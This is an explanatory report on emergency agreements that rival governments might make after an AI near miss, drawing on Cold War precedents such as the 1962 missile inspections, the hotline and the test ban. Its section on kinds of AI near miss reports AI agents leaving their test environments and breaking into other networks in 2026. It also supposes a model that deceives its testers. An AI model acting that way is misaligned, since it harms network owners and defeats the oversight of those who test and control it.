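# Emergency AI agreements between rival powers after a near miss: historical precedents and design

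## What is an emergency AI agreement, and what would count as a near miss?

An emergency agreement is an arrangement that rival governments make in response to a near miss, within days to months, to limit the danger at once. The best-known examples followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. In an emergency AI agreement, two or more governments would respond to a close call with an AI system by agreeing to warn each other of further trouble, to hold back from certain activities, or both. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest three events that might prompt such cooperation even between geopolitical rivals: a terrorist attack that AI made possible, a near-miss crisis, and experimental results that give clear evidence of a severe threat.

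An interim agreement is narrower in that it has a set end date and preserves the status quo while the parties negotiate a fuller text. An emergency agreement may take this form, but a hotline that two governments open after a scare doesn't need an end date. An interim agreement can also come from ordinary negotiations rather than a scare.

### Near miss, accident and crisis

A near miss is an event that could have caused a catastrophe but did not, whether through luck or a late correction. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm. A crisis is a condition between governments that depends on what their leaders believe. In the widely used dataset *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability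 of military hostilities.

One event can fall under more than one of these headings, and a single crisis can contain several near misses. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons, four of them from October and November 1962. It excludes weapons accidents because its subject is human misjudgment.

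A 1961 bomber crash illustrates the difference between an accident and a near miss. On 24 January, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* reports that three of the crew died. The near miss happened inside the bombs, and the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains it using declassified engineering reports. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the safety pins from one bomb and started its arming sequence, but a switch still set to "safe" prevented an explosion. The other bomb hit the ground with its switch turned to "armed", but the same impact had damaged the electrical contacts it needed to detonate.

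Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, later said that the country had escaped a detonation "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross". But the switch on the first bomb worked as its designers intended, so a defender of the arsenal could cite the same facts as proof that the safeguards were sound. A detonation would have disproved that claim, but without one, the only evidence was a few switch positions and an engineer's estimate of how easily they could have been different, and the American government held all of it. A safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories wrote a blunt assessment in 1969, which became public only in 2013.

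The lack of an explosion also weakened the case for repairs. In the mid-1970s a review of the American stockpile could not establish how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials reasoned that since no accidental detonation had occurred, they could commission more studies and make improvements gradually. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers reason similarly, failing to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. A government that wants an agreement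 after an AI near miss has to persuade its rival that a disaster almost happened, usually with evidence that the rival cannot inspect.

Existing AI definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that sets many policy standards, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm, and its article *Name it to tame it* classifies potentially harmful events as "hazards". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm events and near misses as incidents, and use "hazard" for a dangerous condition in a system before any such event. An agreement that required two governments to report "AI incidents" in the OECD's sense would exempt every near miss.

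### Treaties, statements and matching restraints

Governments can record a quick arrangement in several forms, and the faster forms are generally less binding. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the United States Congress, distinguishes three legal categories in American practice. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president can conclude it without the Senate, under an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A non-binding instrument creates no legal duty, though breaking it can still have political consequences. Treaties make up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

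Calling a document a "memorandum of understanding" or a "joint statement" does not determine whether it is legally binding. A memorandum may be binding, depending on its wording and what the parties intended. A joint statement is normally a political commitment rather than a legal one. Reciprocal unilateral measures have no signed text. Each side announces its own restraint and expects the other to match it. The speeds below are rough estimates based on the steps each form requires.

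| Form | Steps on the American side | Likely speed | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Signature, Senate consent, ratification | Many months to years | Binding |
| Executive agreement with Congress's approval | Signature and an act of both houses | Months, or less if Congress has authorised it in advance | Binding |
| Executive agreement on the president's own powers | Signature | Days to weeks | Binding, but open to challenge if Congress objects |
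| Memorandum of understanding | Signature by leaders, ministers or agencies | Days to weeks | Depends on the text |
| Joint statement | Agreement on wording | Hours to days | Political only |
| Reciprocal unilateral measures | An announcement or order by each government | Hours to days | None; either side can reverse its own step |

American law limits the forms an arms control agreement can take. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Policy formulation* bars the government from using any act to "obligate" the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation. Congress met this condition for the Interim Agreement of May 1972, which capped American and Soviet strategic missiles, by passing a law the same year. Mulligan describes the agreement as a five-year stop-gap while the two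 sides negotiated a permanent one.

It is unclear whether the rule would cover an AI agreement. It refers to armed forces and armaments, and a commercial AI model is not obviously either, although a model that can attack computer networks comes closer. A non-binding pledge is arguably exempt because it obligates nobody. Congress can still intervene, as it did when it required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review, binding or not. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to decide whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that non-binding texts can set out the expected terms of later binding ones. This looks like the realistic sequence in an emergency, with an announcement in the first days and a legal text months later.

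### Warning each other and limiting each other

What an agreement requires matters as much as its form. A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding without restricting what either side may possess. Examples include hotlines, advance notice of military exercises, and incident channels, which are standing lines for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. A capability limit restricts what each side may have or develop, for instance by forbidding both to train models above a certain size.

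Limits are harder to agree on quickly because each side needs some assurance about what the other is doing out of sight. Baker and colleagues observe that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. A warning causes the sender some embarrassment and perhaps reveals some secrets, but it does not make the sender fall behind its rivals. States are therefore more likely to agree on confidence-building measures in the first days, although these do less than limits. Lewis and colleagues recommend such measures, but caution that the Moscow–Washington hotline creates an illusion of reliable communication in a crisis, when leaders still distrust one another and depend on data from fallible systems.

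### The AI terms that an agreement would use

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers train a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. An AI agent is a system that can carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, such as sending messages, running code or operating other systems, without a person approving each step.

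Both training and inference run mostly on AI chips, processors built to perform very many simple calculations at once. One such calculation is a FLOP, and engineers measure a training run by the total. Suppose that a developer uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, for 90 days, and that the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses

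10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule would cover this run if the threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but not if it were 10<sup>26</sup>.

Negotiators like such thresholds because chips, unlike model weights, are physical objects that inspectors can count. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat the size of a training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk. They expect that governments may later have to attend to inference and to further training after the main run. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

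### Four kinds of AI near miss

The most familiar possibility is an agent that acts outside its authority, for example by leaving its test environment and breaking into someone else's network, as agents from American laboratories did in 2026. Such an event becomes a full near miss when the agent could have reached something like a power grid but did not. The developer has the best evidence: the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and often a written trace of its reasoning. The victim's network records show an intrusion but may not reveal that software chose the target. If the developer reports the cause, its government would usually know it first. But if the victim is in the rival country, that country's government may see the attack first and mistake it for a deliberate operation.

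People might also use AI to prepare an attack that the authorities stop just in time. Smaller harms of this sort have already occurred; Wei and Heim cite cases in which AI helped plan attacks with explosives. The evidence would resemble that in an ordinary criminal case, with seized materials, suspects and perhaps the plotters' conversations with the model. If the plotters ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have a record of those conversations. The government whose police or intelligence service uncovered the plot would know first, and might hesitate to explain how it found out.

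A military system could almost cause escalation, for example by mistaking a civilian aircraft for an incoming attack until an officer overrules it. Nuclear warning systems have made similar errors. Examples in Lewis and colleagues include an American alert in November 1979, when an exercise tape looked like a real attack, and another in June 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip. Sensor data and command logs would be the decisive evidence, but almost all of them would be secret. The government operating the system would know that its software had erred, while its rival might see only that forces had moved, or nothing at all.

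Alarming test results inside a laboratory are the hardest to classify. A developer might find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or that it deceives the people testing it. Nothing has yet happened outside the laboratory, so the finding would be a hazard under Wei and Heim's scheme. It becomes a near miss if, when the result arrived, the developer was about to release the model or had already given it wide access to internal systems. The developer would know first, then its own government if someone told it, and the rival government perhaps only through a leak or espionage. This evidence is better than anything from Goldsboro in one respect, because a second team can repeat the test on the same weights. A foreign government would still need to know that it was testing the right model, a problem that Scher and Thiergart examine at length. They also judged in 2024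 that the science of evaluation was still at an early stage.

### Why most proposals start with the United States and China

The United States and China have the most advanced models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap is right, a dangerous capability that appears in an American laboratory could appear in a Chinese one well within a year, and a pause by the United States alone would gain little more time than that. China would have reason to want early warning of such a capability.

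*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against AI far beyond human ability, makes the two countries the first members of its governing council. Its reasons are that any AI agreement depends on them and that a smaller group can respond faster. Other states could join later.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States could control frontier AI development through domestic regulation alone, at least in the short term, if strict export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights preserved its lead over China. A seven-month lead leaves little time for that approach, and domestic regulation would not address a near miss in which a Chinese and an American military system misread each other.

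## How did the Cuban Missile Crisis lead to inspections at sea, a hotline and a test ban?

The Cuban Missile Crisis began on 14 October 1962, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. Within two weeks, the US Navy had counted them on the decks of departing Soviet ships. Officials had improvised these inspections in a few days. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and in August they and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both agreements took most of a year, although diplomats had discussed them before the crisis.

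### A settlement made by letter

Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the crisis by exchanging letters. On 27 October Kennedy promised to lift the quarantine and not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its offensive weapons and allowed proper verification. Khrushchev accepted the next day. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that "this time we really were on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

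Khrushchev also secretly received a concession he had asked for, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, but he could not claim it in public. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador that there could be no such deal because the missiles were a matter for NATO, and then added that they would be gone in four or five months. He crossed this passage out of his written report of the meeting, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, a guide to the department's published records of the crisis.

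One of the worst near misses of the crisis probably had no influence on these terms. On the night of 27 October, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, helped keep its captain from deciding to launch a nuclear attack, according to the National Security Archive. Arkhipov gave his only public account of that night in 1997. The leaders in 1962 were reacting to dangers they knew about, such as the death on 27 October of an American pilot whose reconnaissance plane came under fire over Cuba.

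Khrushchev had promised in his letters to Kennedy that the United Nations could verify the removal of the missiles, but he had not consulted the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, who refused to let inspectors into the country. When the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, complained that Moscow had broken its word, the Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov replied that inspection had always depended on Cuban consent.

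The deal also left unclear what counted as "offensive weapons". The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 1606 from USUN, November 2* records that Stevenson and his fellow negotiator John McCloy sent the Soviet side a list only on 2 November, five days after the deal, and apologised for having "neglected to discuss" it over dinner the night before. The Americans wanted Soviet IL-28 bombers to leave as well. Kuznetsov objected that the demand was new and that these were 15-year-old aircraft, fit only for coastal defence. Stevenson and McCloy pointed out that Kennedy had named such weapons from the start and that the bombers could carry nuclear bombs. The argument lasted until 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to remove them within a month and Kennedy lifted the quarantine.

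Negotiators then tried and failed to turn the letters into a formal agreement. McCloy told his Soviet counterparts that a signed promise not to invade would be a treaty and need the Senate's consent. Kennedy also didn't want to protect Castro unconditionally. He wrote to Khrushchev that there need be no fear of invasion "while matters take their present favorable course". In December the Soviet side rejected the last American draft, and the two governments decided to admit in a joint letter to the UN Secretary-General that they could not agree.

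The remaining arrangement was close to a set of reciprocal unilateral measures, but it held. In mid-1963 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) saw no sign that strategic weapons had returned to Cuba, and after becoming president, Lyndon Johnson kept the conditional promise not to invade. The promise was narrow, though, and did not stop Kennedy from approving an expanded programme of covert action against Castro's government in June 1963.

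### Counting missiles from alongside

Castro's refusal left the United States without a way to check that the missiles were removed. On 4 November, Kuznetsov proposed that American ships come alongside Soviet vessels at sea and count the missiles on deck. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 1200 to USUN, November 5* instructed the negotiators to ask for the right to board, but to accept a view from alongside if all the equipment was on or above the main deck.

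American negotiators proposed a detailed procedure on 6 November, and the two governments agreed on it the next day. The Soviet Union would supply the ships' names and sailing times. American vessels would approach closely enough to take photographs, or send unarmed helicopters if the sea was too rough. Soviet crews would uncover some of the missiles. Kuznetsov (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet envoy in New York V.V. Kuznetsov*, recommended that Moscow accept, and passed on an American assurance that nobody wanted the missiles uncovered far enough to reveal their technical characteristics. Both governments understood that the Americans would not stop the ships or open their hatches.

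The first day, 8 November, went badly. According to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, the Soviet ships did not follow the agreed route, and the chief of naval operations told his commanders to find them. The crew of the *Volgoles* refused to uncover anything, though the destroyer *Perry* asked by radio, signal lamp, loudhailer and placard. Washington then gave the American captains a better sentence to use, which reminded the Soviet crews that their own government had agreed.

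The *Volgoles* complied the next morning. The master of the *Leninsky Komsomol* at first agreed to uncover only the nose and tail of one of his eight missiles. He asked his government for instructions, and his crew removed the canvas about six hours after the first American report. Meanwhile, Moscow complained that the Navy had stopped ships improperly. McCloy apologized and blamed a poor interpreter for at least one misunderstanding. On 11 November a destroyer caught up with the last ship, the *Kurchatov*, and the Navy's missile count reached 42, the number Kuznetsov had declared.

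This was good evidence that 42 objects with the size and shape of missiles had left Cuba, but weaker evidence that they were real missiles. The crews removed the canvas but left the watertight seals underneath, and Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told the Navy not to ask for more. US officials had acknowledged in advance, in their instructions of 5 November, that nobody could rule out deception without going aboard and that the Soviet Union could misstate when or where it had taken a photograph. They accepted the procedure because they could combine it with other evidence, such as reconnaissance photographs, which by 1 November had shown bulldozed launch pads at the medium-range missile sites.

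The count could not show that 42 was the right total, because the figure came from the Soviet side. On 30 October the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated that Cuba held at least 72 missiles, made up of 48 medium-range and 24 to 32 intermediate-range ones. Only inspections or surveillance on the island could have tested whether any remained. Even the figures for individual ships caused confusion. *Telegram 1710 from USUN, November 9*, Stevenson's report to Washington, records that McCloy told Kuznetsov on 9 November that the *Labinsk* had carried none of its two declared missiles. The Navy's log lists two on its deck that morning.

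The nuclear warheads were harder to verify because they were small enough to travel below deck. Kuznetsov told the Americans on 8 November that ships had already taken them away and that there was no point in discussing verification. The strategic missiles' warheads had indeed left. Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, reports that the *Aleksandrovsk* sailed with 60 of them on 5 November, but this ship was not on the inspection list. The Navy flew a neutron detector, which might have picked up nuclear material, over the *Bratsk*, one of the ships carrying missiles. The first pass was inconclusive. Later flights over the *Bratsk* and the *Polzunov* found nothing, and the Navy cancelled the rest.

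The Americans also did not know about the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. The Soviet Union had sent 98 tactical warheads, according to the Miami Herald, for short-range weapons meant to destroy an invading fleet. The National Security Archive describes a Soviet plan to secretly leave these weapons in Cuba, on the grounds that the Kennedy–Khrushchev understandings did not cover them. They were still there when Kennedy lifted the quarantine. American analysts had photographs of the storage bunkers for Soviet warheads, but decided the sites could not hold nuclear weapons because they lacked guard posts and extra fencing.

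The tactical nuclear weapons left Cuba on 1 December because the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan had come to distrust Castro. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that Mikoyan told Castro on 22 November that Soviet law forbade the transfer of such weapons, although no such law existed. American verification played no part in their removal. It checked only what the Soviets had declared, so it could not reveal weapons they had hidden.

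The United States could accept this partly because of its reconnaissance flights. New launch sites would have been visible from the air, so Washington had a chance to detect returning missiles even if it had been wrong about how many left. Kennedy insisted on continuing the flights despite Soviet and Cuban objections. But his CIA director, John McCone, warned that the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles still in Cuba could shoot down the planes and so provide cover for new offensive weapons.

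### A telegraph line between the capitals

The crisis also showed how slowly the two governments communicated. Letters between the leaders went through diplomatic channels, where staff had to encode, transmit, decode and translate them. Even reports from New York to Washington took hours. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, a meeting at the Soviet mission on 5 November ended at 9:30 p.m., and the American summary reached Washington at 1:50 the next morning, though part of that time was spent drafting it.

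Official letters could also be hard to interpret. On 26 October Khrushchev suggested that he would remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. His letter of 27 October also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy's advisers thought that a committee had written it. Kennedy answered the first letter and ignored the second. Meanwhile a Soviet intelligence officer, Alexandr Fomin, was sounding out terms through John Scali, a reporter for the television network ABC. A faster line would have let Kennedy ask Khrushchev which letter represented his real position.

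The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. In September 1961 Kennedy had proposed that an international commission study the danger of a "failure of communication". An American draft disarmament treaty of April 1962 called for "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government, and the Soviet Union added a similar proposal to its own draft that July. But both sides had made the idea part of plans for general and complete disarmament, which had little chance of success. According to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history, the Soviet measures could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet programme.

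On 12 December 1962, 45 days after Khrushchev's acceptance, the United States suggested to the disarmament conference in Geneva that governments could adopt such measures individually. It also argued against listing in advance the situations in which they might use the hotline, which avoided a negotiation over what counts as an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on the hotline on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day.

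The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reproduces the hotline agreement, which has only three short operative paragraphs and an annex. Each government agreed to keep the line working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Neither agreed to send warnings, tell the truth or reply. The agreement has no end date, and it needed no inspectors because it did not restrict weapons.

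The hotline was a pair of teletype terminals that printed text, not a telephone line. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Moscow sent messages in Russian and Washington sent them in English, and the receiving side translated them. Each country therefore gave the other four teletype sets that printed in the sender's language, with a year's supply of spare parts.

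The encryption arrangements let the two rivals share a secure line without either having to encrypt its messages with keys the other had made. The United States supplied encoding machines for the Moscow terminal, and the Soviet Union paid for them. Each government made the cipher key tapes for its outgoing messages and gave them to the other's embassy in its capital, which sent them home. The US embassy in Moscow, for example, collected the tapes that the Washington terminal needed to read Soviet messages.

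The Crypto Museum reports that both sides tested the links daily and that accidents cut the cable several times, once when a Finnish farmer dug it up with a bulldozer. The backup circuit was therefore needed. In 1971 the governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into operation in 1978, and in 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts.

The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, and both governments used it again during the 1973 war. The State Department history concludes that the line proved its worth, which is plausible, though nobody can show what would have happened without it. The upgrades are firmer evidence of its value, because both governments kept paying for them through some years when relations were very bad.

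### Three years without tests

The test ban had its origins well before the Cuban Missile Crisis. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific produced about 15 megatons, almost double the predicted yield. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the inhabitants of another atoll. Negotiations on a test ban began in May 1955 and soon ran into the problem of how to detect cheating.

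In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if others did not stop too. The United States and Britain continued. That summer experts from eight countries, including all three nuclear powers, met in Geneva and designed a monitoring system with 170 to 180 posts on land and another 10 on ships. They also concluded that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a tremor to tell whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The two Western powers then offered to suspend their tests for a year at a time while negotiations went on. The Soviet Union carried out one more series, which ended on 3 November 1958, and then all three stopped.

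This moratorium lasted for almost three years without a treaty, a control system or any inspections. It rested on public statements, which the governments kept revising. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that further French tests might force it to resume testing.

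On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, although the United States and Britain had not resumed theirs and France had not continued its own. It exploded a bomb two days later, and the United States resumed testing within two weeks. Because a test takes preparation, the Soviet Union had presumably been getting ready while the moratorium was still in force.

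The moratorium collapsed because a government that had promised very little openly decided to resume testing, not because of the secret testing that had most worried Western negotiators. Better monitoring might have given the Americans earlier warning of the preparations, but it would not have obliged that government to give notice. The case also supports informal restraint, because the moratorium kept three nuclear powers from testing for 34 months while their diplomats could not agree on a test-ban treaty.

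### Leaving out the tests that were hard to verify

Negotiators kept returning to underground explosions. Data from American tests showed that the methods for distinguishing them from earthquakes were less reliable than the Geneva experts had thought, especially for events below 4.75 on the Richter scale. The United States and Britain therefore wanted on-site inspections. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three a year on its territory. The United States and Britain first held that the number should be decided on scientific grounds. They eventually offered to accept seven, but the Soviet Union rejected the offer.

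The parties disagreed about what an inspection would involve, as well as whether to allow three or seven a year. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, they had not settled how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams or what kind of tremor would justify a visit. At one stage the Soviet Union had wanted a veto over the substantive work of the control system. A compromise of five inspections a year would have achieved little if one side could keep inspectors away from the site of a suspected test.

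Negotiators eventually settled on a ban that left out underground tests. The United States and Britain had proposed such a ban in 1962, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced his support for a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Each side believed it could detect tests there with its own equipment from outside the other's territory, a method diplomats later called national technical means.

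Talks among the three powers opened in Moscow on 15 July. The negotiators initialled a text after ten days, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty has five short articles, none of which covers inspection. It prohibits all nuclear explosions in the three environments. The ban includes peaceful explosions because observers could not easily have told them from weapons tests. The treaty also forbids underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border.

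The treaty's exit terms were stricter than those of the moratorium. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its country's supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice, whereas the Soviet Union gave two days' notice in 1961.

The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. More than a hundred states signed. France and China did not, and the nuclear powers moved their tests underground, so the treaty did much more to limit fallout than to slow the arms race. In 1988 six countries proposed an amendment to ban underground tests as well. The amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States made clear at a conference in January 1991 that it would block the change.

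### How much did the crisis cause?

The dates below count from 28 October 1962, when Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms.

| Result | Date | Days | What existed before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navy finishes its count of missiles at sea | 11 November 1962 | 14 | No plan for such a count |
| Kennedy lifts the quarantine | 20 November 1962 | 23 | Nothing |
| The last Soviet nuclear warheads leave Cuba | 1 December 1962 | 34 | Nothing |
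| The hotline memorandum takes effect | 20 June 1963 | 235 | American and Soviet proposals inside larger disarmament plans |
| Three governments sign the test ban | 5 August 1963 | 281 | Seven years of talks and a Western proposal for a similar ban |
| The test ban enters into force | 10 October 1963 | 347 | The same |

The crisis clearly caused the settlement and the inspections at sea, which dealt with weapons that Washington had discovered only two weeks before the deal. The hotline had more than one cause. IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for American engineers, credits the crisis with giving an existing idea momentum. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts more weight on the deadlock in general disarmament talks, which led the two governments to identify communication as common ground. These explanations are compatible. Both the deadlock and the hotline proposal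 predated October 1962, but the United States suggested separating the proposal from the general disarmament talks only after the crisis.

Of the three outcomes, the test ban is the least clearly a result of the crisis. The best argument for a link is that the Soviet Union rejected a partial ban in 1962, before the crisis, and accepted one in 1963. Khrushchev had told Novotný how close war had seemed, and an agreement with Washington would have been a natural response. But fear did not resolve the dispute over inspections, and more than eight months passed between the settlement of the crisis and his speech of July 1963. His worsening quarrel with China could also help explain the change. Although the State Department's history of the hotline treats the crisis as a turning point, its history of the test ban treaty never mentions Cuba and attributes the speed of the final talks to years of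 discussion that had narrowed the disagreements.

The quick cooperation after the crisis was the removal of specific weapons, with rough verification, under a naval blockade and the threat of attack. The test ban was a deeper form of cooperation, but its ten days of drafting followed eight years of argument, and the negotiators finished only after setting aside the kind of test they could not verify from abroad. This record supports a more limited claim than that of Baker and colleagues, who cite the response to the crisis as evidence that severe threats can produce deep and relatively quick cooperation between rivals.

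## Which other close calls produced agreements between rivals, and how quickly?

Rival governments also reached agreements after five later scares. In early 1987, India and Pakistan took about two weeks to agree to separate their armies, while the United States and the Soviet Union took five years to agree on rules for their warships. The other agreements followed a coup in Moscow, a confrontation over a North Korean reactor and the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

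### Rules for warships that kept colliding

An account from the U.S. Naval Institute traces the collisions to the Soviet naval build-up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and to the Vietnam War, which put the two fleets in the same waters. On 10 May 1967, after several close approaches, a Soviet destroyer collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016). Another Soviet ship struck the *Walker* the next day.

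For decades American publications, and later Russian ones, named the wrong Soviet destroyer in the first collision. Streifer and Sabitov (2020) report in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* that the ship was the *Veskii*, and that its identity became known only in 2005, when a Vladivostok newspaper published the story of the destroyer's former commander. The mistake did not harm the later talks, because the rules they produced did not depend on which ship had hit which.

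The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Serious accidents continued between those dates. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew low past an American carrier and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. In November 1970 a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean. A book review from Air University, the US Air Force's college, suggests that Moscow had come to fear that a young and inexperienced officer might start a confrontation between the superpowers.

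A summit then gave the negotiators a deadline. They met in Moscow in October 1971, the week the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit the following May, and again in Washington just before he left. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, they needed only two sessions of nine days each, because naval staffs did the work and kept it out of politics. The US Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. It took effect the same day, according to the catalogue entry for the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*.

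The agreement governs how crews behave but does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use recognised signals when manoeuvring close by. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side should also give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the terms. A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

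Soviet negotiators wanted the text to state how close a ship or aircraft could come, while the US Navy wanted only general rules of conduct. Moscow gave way, with a promise that the question could be revisited. Kissinger, in *NSSM ON US-SOVIET INCIDENTS AT SEA TALKS*, told Nixon that the first round had gone well partly because the Soviet delegation was willing to postpone issues the Americans were not ready to discuss. In 2016 the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee was still complaining that the agreement specified no distances.

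No inspector checks compliance. Crews can see and photograph what the other side does, the navies exchange complaints through their naval attachés, and delegations meet once a year to review the incidents.

In spring 1980 the United States considered postponing that year's meeting. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier. By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft had also broken the rules six times between 11 and 18 April around the *Harlan County*, a landing ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. He warned that the Soviet side could claim the United States had breached the agreement and demand a new negotiation, and he said the meeting was the proper place to seek redress for the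 violations. The American delegation went to Moscow in May as planned but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 the US Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said that when his side raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Two years later he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was speaking for only one of the two navies and gave no annual counts, and new international collision rules signed in October 1972 may also have helped. But he was a hawkish official in an administration that distrusted Soviet promises, so he had little reason to exaggerate how well this agreement worked.

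The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. The United States and eleven other NATO members have signed agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The two sides have sometimes gone several years without holding the annual meetings. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a meeting in May 2021. A year later, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Winkler argued on the agreement's fiftieth anniversary that it was meant for such times.

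The agreement has not ended dangerous behaviour. Russian attack aircraft flew low past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016, and that June a Russian news agency accused an American destroyer of breaking the rules for avoiding collisions in front of a Russian frigate.

### Two armies on the Indian border

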